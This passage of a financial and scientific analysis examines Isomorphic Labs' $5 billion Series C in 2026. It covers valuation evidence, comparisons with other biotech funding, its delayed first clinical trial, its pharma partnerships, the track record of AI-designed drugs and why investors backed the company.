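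| 4 November | Bloomberg reports about $5 billion at about $50 billion | Chip and data centre shares fall |
| 5 November | – | The Nasdaq falls 5.5% |
| 12 November | – | Huang resigns from Nvidia |
| 16 November | – | The S&P 500 falls 2% |
| 17 November | Isomorphic announces $5 billion | – |

In the weeks between Bloomberg's two reports, the Nasdaq fell almost 7% from its high, yet the reported valuation settled at the top of the October range. This is the best evidence of confidence, because it suggests the October decline did not make these investors more cautious. But the evidence is weak, since a range from early talks may reflect what the company hoped for more than what anyone had offered.

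The period after 4 November is harder to interpret because the final valuation is unknown. The round's final size matched Bloomberg's report, but investors may have negotiated a discount on the valuation. The S&P 500 closed on 16 November about 3.6% below its level on 4 November. A discount of that size would take $1.8 billion off a $50 billion valuation, and would be hard to detect because the result could still be described as "about $50 billion".

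The investors might also have found it hard to back out. They may have signed before the selloff, and a venture firm that abandons a deal at the last moment damages its reputation with other founders. If some did withdraw, the round was oversubscribed, so others could have replaced them and kept the total at $5 billion. The announcement therefore shows that enough investors were willing to go ahead in mid-November, but not that they had considered the bad news and decided Isomorphic was still worth $50 billion.

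They also had reason to think that much of the news did not concern Isomorphic. Nvidia's troubles were worrying some AI companies, and Isomorphic needs a lot of computing power, but Hassabis told Bloomberg that it had "very secure compute pipelines". This is plausible because Isomorphic's parent designs its own AI chips and runs its own data centres. A smaller AI drug company that rents computing power would be more exposed to a shortage.

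Six days after the round, Eluri reported that, according to investors, they no longer backed a company just because it was labelled AI, and money was moving towards companies with drugs in trials. The round was therefore not a sign that investors wanted AI biotechs in general.

### Were these biotech's two largest cash infusions of the year?

Jensen's claim holds among venture rounds. The largest rival in Buntz's list is Earendil Labs, which uses AI to develop antibodies and other biologics. It reported $787 million in financing in March but did not break the total down by round, so its largest single round may have been much smaller. NewLimit ($435 million), Beeline ($426.3 million) and Chai Discovery ($400 million) are next. Isomorphic's May round alone was larger than these four amounts combined (about $2.05 billion).

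Buntz's list also differs from BioSpace's in the ranking below Isomorphic. BioSpace's list of the five largest rounds of the first half omits Earendil and Ollin Biosciences, an eye-drug company that raised $330 million in June. It includes Corxel at $287 million, but Buntz notes that this was a package of "up to" that amount and could find documents for only $7.5 million of it.

A stronger objection is that some of Isomorphic's money came from its parent, Alphabet. Buntz left the company out of the ranking because Alphabet's control means it is not an independent startup. But the claim holds even if only outside money counts. Outsiders' share would fall below Earendil's $787 million only if Alphabet and its two funds had supplied more than 62% of the May round or more than 84% of the November round. They could have supplied that much in May, but Thrive led that round and would normally have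 made one of the largest investments.

Initial public offerings don't come close either. Parabilis's record $670 million was less than a third of Isomorphic's May round.

The claim is harder to check for listed companies, which can sell more shares in a follow-on offering or borrow. These sources bring in far more than venture capital does. Biopharma companies raised $10.79 billion from financings of all kinds in January 2026 alone, according to *2026 kicks off with $10.8B January financing haul* (Lanier, 2026), while BioCentury's venture total for the first half averages about $3 billion a month. Few listed biotechs are valuable enough to sell $2.1 billion of new shares at once, so Isomorphic's rounds are probably larger than any follow-on offering too. But large drugmakers often sell bonds to pay for acquisitions, and a single bond sale can exceed $5 billion. If "the biotech sector" includes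 those companies and "cash infusions" includes loans, the claim may well be false. It makes most sense if it refers only to venture rounds, which are all that BioPharma Dive's own funding database covers.

Acquisitions were larger still, and four in the first half of 2026 cost more than $10 billion each. But when a drugmaker buys a biotech, the money goes to the biotech's shareholders in exchange for their shares, whereas in a venture round the company receives the money and can spend it on research.

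### How large is $5 billion?

The November round was two-thirds larger than the previous biotech record, the $3 billion that Altos Labs raised in 2022. It brought Isomorphic's three announced rounds to $7.7 billion, a total that MoveTheNeedle.news also gives, and 92% of that came in 2026. The amounts listed in Buntz's ranking for 50 companies since their founding add up to about $15.2 billion, so Isomorphic has raised about half as much as all 50 together. Many of Buntz's totals are minimums, so the true proportion is probably somewhat lower.

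The round's relative size depends a good deal on which market it is compared with. For US venture funding, the table uses S&P Global's 2025 total for biotech and the wider life sciences total from Orrick and PitchBook's *Life Sciences Snapshot Q1 2026*, which runs to 22 December 2025.

| Comparison | Total | $5 billion as a share |
|---|---|---|
| US biopharma IPOs, 2026 to 19 October | $8.19 billion | 61% |
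| US biotech venture funding, 2025 | $13.3 billion | 38% |
| Biotech venture funding, first half of 2026 (BioCentury) | just over $18 billion | about 27% |
| US life sciences venture funding, 2025 | $32.6 billion | 15% |
| AI venture funding worldwide, third quarter of 2026 (Crunchbase) | $102 billion | 4.9% |
| All venture funding worldwide, third quarter of 2026 (KPMG) | $170.9 billion | 2.9% |

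The 26 companies in the IPO total each had to persuade stock market investors, and many had drugs in trials. Including Windward Bio and ADARx, which listed later, the total is about $9 billion, and Isomorphic's round would equal 55% of that. A $5 billion sum is much more familiar to AI investors. Anthropic had raised 13 times as much in one round in the second quarter.

The round was also more than twice as large as the total raised by AI drug companies in China in the first nine months of 2026. 虎嗅网 counted 57 rounds there in that period, worth almost 15.8 billion yuan, or about $2.2 billion at the exchange rate 刘 uses. That was more than three times the Chinese total for all of 2025.

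The data firm Tracxn counted $4.9 billion of equity funding for British life sciences companies in 2026, over 124 rounds, according to The Biotech Times' *UK life sciences raises $4.9bn in 2026 as round count falls* (2026). The article appeared two days after Isomorphic announced its Series C, but the total is smaller than that $5 billion round, so Tracxn cannot have counted the round in full. If Tracxn counted the $2.1 billion May round, all other British life sciences companies together had raised about $2.8 billion.

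The comparison with Recursion is the most awkward for Isomorphic's investors. Recursion, which bought Exscientia, also uses AI to find drugs and has some in clinical trials. 虎嗅网 puts its stock market value at about $1.9 billion. At $50 billion, Isomorphic would be worth about 26 times as much, and the $5 billion it raised in November is more than two and a half times Recursion's market value. The two valuations aren't strictly comparable, because Recursion's shareholders can sell at the quoted price on any trading day and have no special protection such as a liquidation preference. But such a preference could explain only a small part of the difference. Most of it must exist because investors believe Isomorphic's method is far better, or because private AI investors will pay more than the stock market would.

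*Isomorphic Labs Raised $5 Billion in a Series C* (2026), an article on the hedge fund site HedgeCo.Net, gave a larger total for the industry after the announcement. It reported that drug-discovery startups had raised a record $23.2 billion in 2026. It credited "figures cited by Quartz" but did not specify the original database, the period covered or the definition of a drug-discovery startup.

Without those details, Isomorphic's share of the $23.2 billion could be anywhere from 9%, if the total includes only the May round, to 31%, if it includes both. In the second case, all other companies raised $16.1 billion in ten and a half months, but BioCentury counted about $16 billion, excluding Isomorphic, in the first half alone. The Quartz figure would then have to cover a narrower group of companies or leave out many of the later rounds. If it covers only rounds before the Series C, adding that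 round would bring the year's total to $28.2 billion. Calling the total a "record" also suggests a narrow category, since PitchBook counted $49.1 billion of venture investment in US life sciences in 2021.

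## Drug programmes, partnerships and the delayed first trial

Dina reports that Hassabis told Bloomberg Isomorphic had more than 20 drug programmes under way in November 2026. None had reached a human trial, according to pharmaphorum's *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn in massive third round* (2026). The company's own programmes are in cancer and immunology, but it has not named a drug, target or specific disease.

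A programme can be anything from a newly chosen protein to a molecule that is nearly ready for patients. Chemists look for hits, which are molecules that act on the target protein, improve the best of them into leads, and then pick one candidate. The candidate needs safety studies in animals, usually in two species, and a manufacturing process that meets medical standards. These steps can easily take a year. Isomorphic has not said how far along any programme is, or how many of the 20 belong to its partners, so the number is a better measure of how busy the company is than of how close it is to a trial.

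### The preclinical results

Isomorphic Labs said in its Series C announcement that its work was "yielding positive preclinical results", both in its own programmes and with partners. The company did not publish the supporting data, as MoveTheNeedle.news pointed out, or say which candidate it would test first. "Positive" could mean that a molecule blocked a protein in a test tube, shrank tumours in mice, or passed a month of safety tests in animals, and far more molecules achieve the first of these than the last.

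The most detailed laboratory results made public so far are for Target D, the unnamed protein in Jaderberg's September review. In 凤凰网's account, a drug designer gave an AI agent the target, the effect the molecule should have on it, and the required selectivity, solubility and ability to cross cell membranes. The agent searched for two to four days, first trying many different chemical skeletons and then concentrating on the most promising ones. Because the requirements conflict, it looked for molecules on the Pareto frontier, where no property can improve without another getting worse.

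Researchers then compared the agent's molecules with published ones that human experts had taken three to five years to develop. They measured concentration-response curves, which show how a molecule's effect on its target's activity changes as the concentration rises. An openly promotional article by 凤凰网 reported that the AI molecules did very well and became starting points for further development.

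Drugmakers' archives sometimes hold better molecules than the best published one, though, and an AI system trained on the literature may benefit from the work it is competing with. A starting point for a drug also needs optimisation and animal tests.

Jaderberg went further in a statement quoted by Dina, saying "Our hypothesis has been proven." Dina also reports that he described the company as in its "first innings". Both can be true if the hypothesis was that AI can design good molecules quickly, which Target D supports for one protein. It is too early to have proved that AI can make better medicines, because no patient has taken one of the company's drugs.

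### The forecasts for a first trial

Isomorphic's leaders have been predicting a first trial since early 2025.

| Date | Speaker | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Hassabis | Trials by the end of 2025 |
| July 2025 | Murdoch | Preparing for human trials |
| January 2026 | Hassabis | Trials by the end of 2026 |
| April 2026 | Jaderberg | Human studies soon, no firm date |
| May 2026 | Hassabis | Still the end of 2026; the 2025 forecast had meant preclinical work |
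| 2 November 2026 | Jaderberg | Drug work still preclinical |
| 17 November 2026 | Hassabis | No new date, more to announce in 2027 |

Hassabis originally said on a panel at the World Economic Forum in Davos that he hoped to have "some AI-designed drugs in clinical trials by the end of the year", according to Bloomberg Law's *DeepMind's Hassabis Sees AI-Designed Drug Trials This Year* (2025). A year later, also in Davos, he moved the date to the end of 2026, which Reuters' *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline* (2026) described as a delay. In April, Jaderberg told a London audience that the company was preparing for human studies but gave no firm date, Mugglehead reported.

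In May 2026 Hassabis gave Bloomberg a different explanation, saying that he "misspoke" in 2025 and had been referring to preclinical trials, which the company had since begun (Quartz, 2026). He would not name the drug or the disease.

Other evidence makes it hard to accept that Hassabis simply said the wrong word on the panel. SCI's *AI designed drugs in trials this year, says Google DeepMind chief* gives a longer version of his answer, in which he also talks about clinical trials and adds "that's the plan". Six months later Murdoch, then Isomorphic's president, talked about preparing for human trials in an interview with Fortune (2025). When Hassabis announced the new date in January 2026, Reuters reported it alongside the old one and mentioned no correction.

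On 17 November, Hassabis declined to repeat the end-of-2026 target for a first trial but said the company was on track with its regulatory submissions. Before a first trial, a company sends regulators its animal safety results, manufacturing details and study plan. In the US, the trial can start 30 days after filing unless the FDA objects, so a December start was still possible in theory. But Hassabis would probably have repeated the target if he had expected to meet it. Isomorphic had announced no trial by early December, and 2027 now looks like the earliest realistic date.

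A slip of a year or two is common in drug development, but it matters more at Isomorphic than at most companies because speed is a large part of what it offers. Hassabis said on the same 2025 panel that the company was working to cut drug discovery from a decade or more to "weeks or months". The agent designed molecules for Target D in days, yet the company was nearly six years old and had not yet tested a drug in people. Some of those years went into building the software. The rest of the delay probably comes from work that IsoDDE speeds up much less, such as choosing targets, testing in animals and manufacturing.

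### What the partners paid

Large drugmakers have seen more of Isomorphic's work than the public has, so their payments are some indication of what they thought of it. Only the payments for the two oldest deals are public, and BioSpace reports them.

| Partner | Announced | Upfront | Possible milestones | Work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eli Lilly | January 2024 | $45 million | Up to $1.7 billion | Small molecules for undisclosed targets |
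| Novartis | January 2024, expanded February 2025 | $37.5 million | Up to $1.2 billion | Small molecules for undisclosed targets |
| Johnson & Johnson | January 2026 | – | – | Several targets and types of drug |
| MSD | 19 November 2026 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Small molecules for one cancer target |

Fortune (2026) reports that the Lilly and Novartis work focuses on mutated proteins common in pancreatic, lung and colorectal cancers. If that is right, Isomorphic took on some of the hardest targets in the industry, which would help to explain why no drug has reached a trial.

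Lilly cannot get its $45 million upfront payment back if every molecule fails, so the payment shows how much it was prepared to lose. The largest milestones usually come at approval or when sales reach a certain level, and by then Lilly would have a valuable product and could afford to pay. A drugmaker can therefore promise a large milestone total even for work it expects to fail.

If the whole $1.7 billion fell due on approval in ten years' time, and the chance of approval was 4%, the expected payment would be $68 million. If Lilly could earn 10% a year on its money elsewhere, that would be worth about $26 million today, less than the $45 million upfront payment. This is only an illustration, because real contracts spread milestones over several drugs and many steps, and the early milestones are smaller and much more likely to be paid.

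The upfront payments were only about 3% of each deal's maximum value, and they were small for the companies that made them. Lilly's $45 million was roughly 0.4% of the $11 billion or so it spent on research and development in 2024. At that price, Lilly could sensibly have signed the deal just to find out whether the technology worked.

In February 2025 Novartis added up to three more programmes on the same financial terms, according to Pharma Focus Europe's *Isomorphic Labs Announces Novartis Collaboration Expansion* (2025). This was a better endorsement than the original deal, because Novartis had by then watched Isomorphic work on its targets for a year. Isomorphic might have demanded better terms, though, if the early results had been spectacular.

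In its May 2026 funding announcement, Isomorphic Labs (2026) called its partnerships "significant validation" of its approach. Other AI companies could make the same argument. Boltz, developer of the open Boltz models, reports partnerships with six of the world's 20 largest drugmakers (Dogum, *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026*). Lilly was also a leading investor in the stock market listing of Insilico Medicine, another AI drug company. Large drugmakers were evidently trying several suppliers at once.

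### Who does the work

MSD, known as Merck in North America, announced its collaboration two days after the Series C. Isomorphic will supply molecular designs, and MSD will provide data and handle preclinical work, trials, manufacturing and sales, according to Morningstar's *Merck, Isomorphic Labs Enter Strategic Research Collaboration* (2026). Isomorphic will receive milestone payments and tiered royalties, a share of sales that normally rises as sales grow.

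Isomorphic can also choose to pay part of the development costs in return for higher royalties, and it has plenty of cash to do so after its two funding rounds of 2026. If the company announces such a choice, it will be informative because Isomorphic would be risking its own money on a particular molecule after seeing how it performed.

The Johnson & Johnson deal divides the work in a similar way. Isomorphic Labs (2026) explained in January that it makes the predictions and designs on computers, while Johnson & Johnson runs the laboratory tests and takes the programmes forward. A partner could therefore be the first to test one of Isomorphic's molecules in people, on a schedule Isomorphic doesn't control. Murdoch told Fortune in 2025 that Isomorphic planned to run the early trials of its own drugs and then license them to larger companies. Isomorphic would then avoid most of the cost of Phase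 3 but have to share the profits.

### How AI-designed drugs have fared

Bloomberg said in the report that Dina cites that no regulator had approved an AI-designed drug by 17 November 2026. Whether that is true depends on what counts as AI-designed. In early 2020, BenevolentAI used its software to suggest that baricitinib, Lilly's arthritis pill, might help patients with COVID-19, and the FDA approved it for that use in 2022. The software found a new use for a molecule that chemists had designed years before. In other cases, AI picks the target and people design the molecule, or the reverse. "AI-designed" usually means that AI proposed the molecule or did much to shape it, and that is the meaning that matters for Isomorphic.

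Insilico's rentosertib meets even a strict definition of an AI-discovered drug. The company used AI both to pick the target, an enzyme called TNIK, and to generate the molecule. Insilico says it took less than 30 months to get from choosing the target to a first human trial. The drug is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years.

Insilico tested it on 71 patients in China in a Phase 2a trial, with results published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. Patients took either a placebo or the drug on one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks. Doctors measured forced vital capacity, the volume of air a person can blow out after a full breath, which normally falls as the disease gets worse. This volume rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the 18 patients who took 60 milligrams once a day and fell by an average of 20.3 millilitres in the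 17 who took the placebo.

The gap of about 119 millilitres is encouraging, but the groups were tiny. The margins of error published for the two groups imply that the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of about 10 millilitres to a gain of about 250. Safety was the trial's main measure, and side effects were somewhat more common on the drug, affecting 83% of patients at that dose compared with 71% on placebo. A much larger and longer trial would have to confirm the benefit.

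Zasocitinib has far stronger results, but the case for calling it AI-designed is weaker. Nimbus Therapeutics and Schrödinger developed it mainly with physics simulations like those in FEP+, helped by machine learning. The pill treats psoriasis by blocking TYK2, an enzyme that carries immune signals. In a Phase 2b trial with 259 patients, skin symptoms improved by at least 75% after 12 weeks in about two-thirds of those on the two highest doses, compared with 6% of those on a placebo. Takeda, which bought the drug for $4 billion upfront, reported in December 2025 that zasocitinib had met the main goals of two Phase 3 trials.

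Researchers already knew that blocking TYK2 works, because the FDA had approved another TYK2 drug for psoriasis in 2022. The hard part was blocking TYK2 without also blocking closely related proteins, a problem well suited to computers. Zasocitinib therefore supports the idea that software can produce an excellent molecule for a proven target. It is less useful for judging whether AI can find drugs where the biology is uncertain.

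Recursion has mostly used AI to find uses for molecules that already existed. Its software compares images of cells to identify compounds that make diseased cells look healthier. REC-994, a treatment for clusters of leaky blood vessels in the brain, proved safe in a Phase 2 trial with 62 patients. On scans at 12 months, a high dose appeared to shrink the lesions, but the effect did not hold up with longer treatment, and Recursion dropped the drug in May 2025.

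Another of Recursion's drugs, REC-4881, came from Takeda and is for an inherited condition that fills the bowel with polyps. In results from 2025, it reduced polyp tissue by a median of 43% after 13 weeks, but the trial had only a handful of patients and no placebo group. REC-617, a cancer drug that Recursion acquired with Exscientia, fits the stricter definition better. In early results, one patient with ovarian cancer had a lasting partial response, meaning the tumours shrank substantially.

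More companies reached trials in 2026. Dogum's November review mentions early clinical results for two drugs from Enveda, which uses AI to look for medicines among natural compounds, and a Phase 1 pill for ulcerative colitis from Montai Therapeutics. Enveda raised $311 million after its results. Its drugs are another borderline case, since the AI finds molecules that already exist in nature.

### From 20 programmes to approved drugs

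*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) found that 21 of the 24 AI-discovered drugs that had completed Phase 1 succeeded, or 88%. In Phase 2, four of ten did, or 40%. The trade group BIO's figures for the whole industry from 2011 to 2020 are 52% for Phase 1 and 29% for Phase 2.

The difference in Phase 1 is large and makes sense, because a carefully designed molecule should be better absorbed and have fewer unwanted effects. The Phase 2 result is weak evidence, because even if each AI drug had the ordinary 29% chance, four or more out of ten would succeed about a third of the time. The study also counted repurposed drugs and vaccines, so its success rates may not apply to molecules that AI designed from scratch.

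A drug that enters Phase 1 has about an 8% chance of approval, according to BIO. Rebecca Paul, Isomorphic's head of drug design, gave a similar estimate, saying that 90% of compounds entering the clinic fail (quoted by preipomedia in *The Breakdown*). If 20 of Isomorphic's programmes entered Phase 1 and each had that 8% chance, the expected number of approvals would be 1.6 (20 × 0.08), and one or two would be the most likely outcome. There would be a 19% chance of no approvals (0.92²⁰) and a 21% chance of three or more.

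This assumes that the programmes succeed or fail independently. But Isomorphic's programmes come from the same software, so a flaw in it could cause several to fail together, and an advance could help them all. The estimate is also optimistic in one respect, because some programmes will never reach Phase 1.

The next table shows what would happen if Isomorphic matched the AI success rates that Jayatunga and colleagues found, and BIO's averages for the later stages. The last column gives the number of drugs that would have to enter Phase 1 each year to produce 100 approvals a year.

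| Assumption | Chance of approval | Approvals from 20 drugs | Phase 1 entries for 100 approvals a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry average throughout | 8% | 1.6 | 1,250 |
| AI rate in Phase 1 only | 13% | 2.6 | about 760 |
| AI rates in Phases 1 and 2 | 18% | 3.7 | about 550 |

Hassabis's aim is "hundreds of drugs a year". If he means approved drugs, more than 1,000 new drugs would have to enter trials every year to produce 200 approvals, even at the most favourable success rate in the table. The FDA approves about 50 new drugs a year from the entire industry. He may well mean drugs that Isomorphic designs and hands to partners, which is much more realistic. If 100 new candidates entered trials each year, about eight a year would be approved at the industry's average success rate, which would still be extraordinary for one company.

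Getting much beyond that would require fewer failures in Phase 2, many of which come from a badly chosen target. One argument is that IsoDDE could help because it models how proteins change shape and finds hidden pockets. Dubach, a blogger who discussed the trial evidence in March 2026, called this "plausible but unproven". More accurate structures could let chemists reach new targets, but chemists would still need to know which of those targets cause disease. Dogum doubts that AI will cure most diseases within ten years because so much of the underlying biology is still unknown.

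## Why investors put so much money into one company

Investors quoted in Isomorphic's two press releases of 2026 say they backed it for the breadth of its method and the quality of its people. Their comments are short and friendly, with no mention of price or doubts. Analysts, journalists and Hassabis have suggested other reasons, including Alphabet's computing power, the habits of technology investors, and a wish to buy before trial results arrive.

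The November round was so large mainly because investors valued Isomorphic so highly. Its reported valuation was $50 billion, compared with $3.8 billion for Chai Discovery in July. If both valuations include the new money, Isomorphic's investors bought 10% of the company for $5 billion, and Chai's bought 10.5% for $400 million. Explaining the size of Isomorphic's round therefore mostly means explaining why investors thought the company was worth about 13 times as much as Chai.

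### A method for many drugs

In the November announcement by Isomorphic Labs, Greenoaks founder Neil Mehta called drug discovery an optimisation problem of "almost infinite scale" and said Isomorphic's models could systematically map the path to new medicines. Konstantine Buhler of Sequoia pointed to the company's foundational technology and growing portfolio of drug candidates. In May, Ruth Porat, Alphabet's president and chief investment officer, praised the platform's early promise in the Series B announcement by Isomorphic Labs (2026).

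Investors like that a company pays to build its models once and can then use them on any number of targets. Hassabis made this argument to Fortune after the May round, saying, "We don't measure ourselves by one individual program" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Demis Hassabis on his rush to ‘solve all disease’*).

Isomorphic would have to produce many drugs to justify a $50 billion valuation, though. Takeda paid $4 billion upfront for the psoriasis pill zasocitinib, so the valuation equals the price of 12 or 13 such drugs. An investor who wants 20% a year for ten years needs the shares to rise 6.2-fold, which would make the company worth about $310 billion, or the price of 77 such drugs. Isomorphic's 20 or so current programmes could not support that unless they produced one of the best-selling drugs in history, so its investors must be counting on programmes that don't exist yet.

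The public evidence for such a method is IsoDDE's benchmark lead, its ability to handle both small molecules and antibodies, and the partners' willingness to sign up for more work. One weakness is that clinical trials don't scale like software. Running the models on another target adds little cost, but every drug needs its own trials, at hundreds of millions of dollars each. Partners can pay for the trials in return for most of the profit.

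Rivals could also catch up. Jory Bell, a partner at the venture firm Playground Global, thinks "the special sauce" is in the data and that every new biotech will use AI anyway, according to *Pharma Races to Scale AI as Billions Flow into Drug Discovery* in the biotechnology trade magazine GEN. Playground backs a company that collects such data, so Bell has a financial interest in this view. Rohan Ganesh of Obvious Ventures told the magazine that an accurate model is meaningless unless it changes the pace of drug development or the chance of success in trials, and Isomorphic has no trial results.

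A general preference for platforms over single drugs can't explain much of the investment in Isomorphic Labs, so investors must have liked its platform in particular. Sharad Chandra Vinayak of the research firm DelveInsight told BioSpace that this preference was a defining theme of early 2026, with Isomorphic the best example. But three of the other four companies on BioSpace's list of the five largest rounds had a drug in trials. Mike Nelson, a partner at the law firm Cooley, said in the same article that money remained concentrated in later-stage drugs. Later-stage rounds raised $4.5 billion over 51 deals in the first quarter, the most for a first quarter in recent years.

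### The people

In May, the investors who knew Isomorphic best talked mostly about its staff. Joshua Kushner of Thrive said he had grown more confident in the team over the past year, and Krishna Yeshwant of GV called the team's calibre "unmatched". Zercher of PitchBook told BioSpace that the company's "DeepMind halo" and Alphabet's backing let it operate outside the usual rules.

AlphaFold is a good reason for Isomorphic's prestige, and AI companies pay a lot for people who understand both machine learning and biology. In April 2026 Anthropic bought Coefficient Bio, a drug discovery startup with roughly ten employees, for about $400 million, or about $40 million per person. At that price, the 200 or so people who worked at Isomorphic in spring 2025 would be worth $8 billion, which is only a fraction of $50 billion. The comparison is crude because Coefficient also had technology and Isomorphic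 has hired more people since.

Xaira Therapeutics is a better test of how much money scientific reputation can raise. One of its co-founders, David Baker, won half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and Hassabis and Jumper shared the other half. Xaira launched that year with more than $1 billion, a huge sum for a new company but about a fifth of Isomorphic's Series C. It raised the money before the prize was announced, when Baker's reputation was presumably a little weaker.

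Investors betting on Hassabis personally were getting only part of his time. In early April he described running Isomorphic as a "second workday" that began around 10pm, according to The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis says Google DeepMind had to return to its startup roots* (2026). Garfinkle writes that he regularly works until 4am, which leaves about six hours for the drug company and everything else Alphabet needs from him. He may have had more time by November if he had given up running DeepMind. Murdoch, who founded the company with Hassabis, was no longer its president when Pratty (2026) covered the May round in *DeepMind spinout Isomorphic Labs raises $2.1bn*. The investors probably relied on Jaderberg for much of the daily management, and Mehta named him alongside Hassabis in a November statement.

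### Alphabet's money and computers

Alphabet's support very likely mattered to outside investors, although none of those quoted in the two press releases mentions it as a reason to invest. It makes Isomorphic much less likely to have to sell shares cheaply in a bad market, which protects existing shareholders. However, Alphabet has no known obligation to keep funding Isomorphic, and its own spending on data centres has grown enormously.

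The parent also supplies computing power, and Hassabis called that supply secure while Nvidia was in turmoil. Isomorphic nevertheless appears to use Nvidia chips rather than relying solely on Google's own.

AI models run mostly on graphics processing units (GPUs), and Nvidia dominates the market for them. Google designs an alternative, the tensor processing unit (TPU), and rents out both through Google Cloud. Isomorphic has used Google Cloud since it began, according to *How Isomorphic Labs uses AI models to explore new frontiers* (Yakneen and Maniar, 2024). Yakneen, then the company's chief technology officer, wrote that it could run models on thousands of GPUs and that its chemists used a large fleet of them to screen compounds. The company still advertises its "vast GPU fleets" on its website (Isomorphic Labs' *Our Tech*).

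Isomorphic Labs' job advert *Senior Software Engineer, ML Platform (Stability & Infrastructure)*, which was online in April 2026, lists familiarity with Nvidia's GPUs as essential and experience with TPUs as "nice to have". The company's advert *Software Engineer (Technical Infrastructure), London* makes the same distinction. Isomorphic thus seems to run mainly on Nvidia chips in Google's data centres, though job adverts are indirect evidence and the balance may have shifted since.

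If so, Hassabis's secure supply depends more on Google's buying power than on independence from Nvidia. Nick Robbins, an executive at CoreWeave, told The Information that the top users of TPUs, including Google itself, are also among the largest buyers of GPUs. CoreWeave rents out Nvidia chips, so Robbins has a commercial interest in saying this, but his claim is consistent with the adverts. In a shortage, Google would be among the first customers Nvidia supplied, and Isomorphic could move some of its work to TPUs after adapting and testing its software. A rival could also rent TPUs from Google, but it would probably have a weaker claim on them than Isomorphic, which Google's parent controls.

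Computing doesn't obviously explain why Isomorphic needed so much cash. Hassabis told Garfinkle that more computing power was the obvious near-term use of the May money, but that the company needed less of it than a laboratory trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Renting 10,000 GPUs around the clock at $3 an hour each would cost about $263 million a year, or $1.3 billion over five years, less than a fifth of the $7.1 billion Isomorphic raised in 2026. Whatever Isomorphic pays Google Cloud also goes back to Alphabet, so investing in the company costs Alphabet somewhat less than it appears to.

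### Investors from outside biotech

Zercher's other explanation is that rounds like Isomorphic's give technology investors somewhere to put money in biotech. Greenoaks, Sequoia and Thrive all fit this description. Greenoaks and Sequoia were among the four firms that led Anthropic's $65 billion round earlier in the year, at a valuation of $965 billion, according to *Demis Hassabis raises $2.1 billion for Isomorphic Labs*, an entry on the news aggregator FeedBagel. Thrive is an investor in OpenAI.

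A $50 billion valuation for a leading AI company in medicine may look modest to an investor who has just valued Anthropic at $965 billion. A biotech specialist would be more likely to compare Isomorphic with Recursion, which is valued at about $1.9 billion. Technology investors are used to judging a company by how fast its models improve and how large its market could be, and Isomorphic can offer evidence on both long before it has any from patients. *Isomorphic Labs Raised $5 Billion in a Series C* describes the investment as a bet that computational design will cut the time and cost of getting a molecule to trial.

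Fund size also matters, because specialist biotech investors could have joined Isomorphic's $5 billion Series C but could hardly have led it. Venture firms spread their risk, and a fund might put no more than a tenth of its money into one company. The European biotech investor Forbion raised $2.6 billion in October. A tenth of that is $260 million, and it would take 19 or 20 investments of that size to fill the round.

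None of the ten investors that Isomorphic has named across its three rounds invests only in biotech. GV, which invests often in biotech, comes closest, but it belongs to Alphabet. Andreessen Horowitz funds biology companies along with many other kinds. Isomorphic did not name several of the new investors in November, so one of them may be a biotech specialist.

No drugmaker appears on the list either. This is more surprising, because Lilly, Novartis and Johnson & Johnson have seen Isomorphic's work from the inside, and drugmakers do buy shares in AI companies. Dogum reports that Bristol Myers Squibb led a $237 million round for Pathos AI in October and that AbbVie's venture arm joined a $25 million financing for PsiThera in November. Isomorphic may not have wanted a drugmaker as a shareholder while it was working for that company's competitors. But the three companies best placed to judge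 its molecules have so far paid for specific projects and not, as far as anyone knows, for shares in it.

Healthcare specialists sometimes fund preclinical AI platforms. Foresite Capital, for example, helped fund Xaira. Technology investors gave Chai and Boltz far less than they gave Isomorphic, so although their money made a $5 billion round possible, it doesn't explain why they chose Isomorphic.

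### The state-linked funds

MGX, Temasek and the UK's Sovereign AI Fund invested in both rounds. Neither press release quotes any of them, but the British government stressed in its own announcement in May that Isomorphic was British-founded. The Sovereign AI Fund presumably wants Britain to own part of the AI companies that start there, given its name.

The motives of the other two have to be inferred. MGX, which Abu Dhabi set up in 2024 to invest in AI, also owns shares in OpenAI, so Isomorphic looks like part of a wider bet on the technology. Temasek, Singapore's state investor, has backed an Alphabet health company before, putting $800 million into Verily in 2017. Both can also wait longer than a typical venture fund, which has to return its investors' money after about ten years. Isomorphic's first drug may take most of that time to reach the market. In a LinkedIn post quoted in GEN,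 Dov Gertz, who runs the AI drug company Converge Bio, wrote that patients shouldn't expect a molecule designed by generative AI for another seven years.

MGX and Temasek, unlike the British fund, could have supplied a large part of the May round. They do less to explain the November round because Greenoaks and Sequoia led it, and lead investors normally negotiate the price.

### Momentum and timing

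The return of every earlier investor in November and the oversubscription look like signs of momentum, where a round attracts investors partly because it is popular. Such investors worry about missing the next Google and take some comfort from the judgement of Sequoia or Andreessen Horowitz.

The return of the existing investors is weaker evidence of confidence in the company than it seems. Three of the seven belong to Alphabet, so the group made at most five separate decisions. Early investors also often have the right to buy enough new shares to keep their percentage of the company. If Temasek owned 2% before the $5 billion round, it would have had to buy 2% of the round, or $100 million, just to stay at 2%. Still, these investors could have declined, and they have probably seen results that the public hasn't, so outsiders would have had reason to worry if any of them had stayed away.

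Oversubscription is weaker evidence, because investors who expect to receive only part of what they ask for have a reason to ask for more than they want.

According to GEN, Andrii Buvailo, an analyst of AI in biotech, gave two possible explanations for the May round. One is that Thrive and Alphabet believed deeply in the technology and wanted to own more of the company before trial results changed its price. The other is that valuations in AI drug discovery had lost all connection with clinical proof, and investors were chasing "computational promise on its own terms".

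Buying before the results is only a good idea if they are likely to be better than the price implies. Suppose good first results would double a $50 billion company's value to $100 billion, and bad ones would cut it to $20 billion. The current price is fair if the chance of good results is 37.5%. An investor who thinks the chance is 60% should buy now, since by that estimate the company is worth $68 billion on average. One who thinks it is 25% should wait, because the average is then only $40 billion. So Buvailo's first reading requires investors to be confident in the molecules, because fear of being late doesn't justify buying early.

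His second reading does not fit easily with the rest of the market. If investors everywhere had stopped caring about clinical proof, Recursion would not be so cheap, and Iambic would have had an easier time on the stock market in October. It could still be true for a few private companies with wealthy technology backers. For now, both readings predict a very large round before the first trial.

### Why rivals raised less

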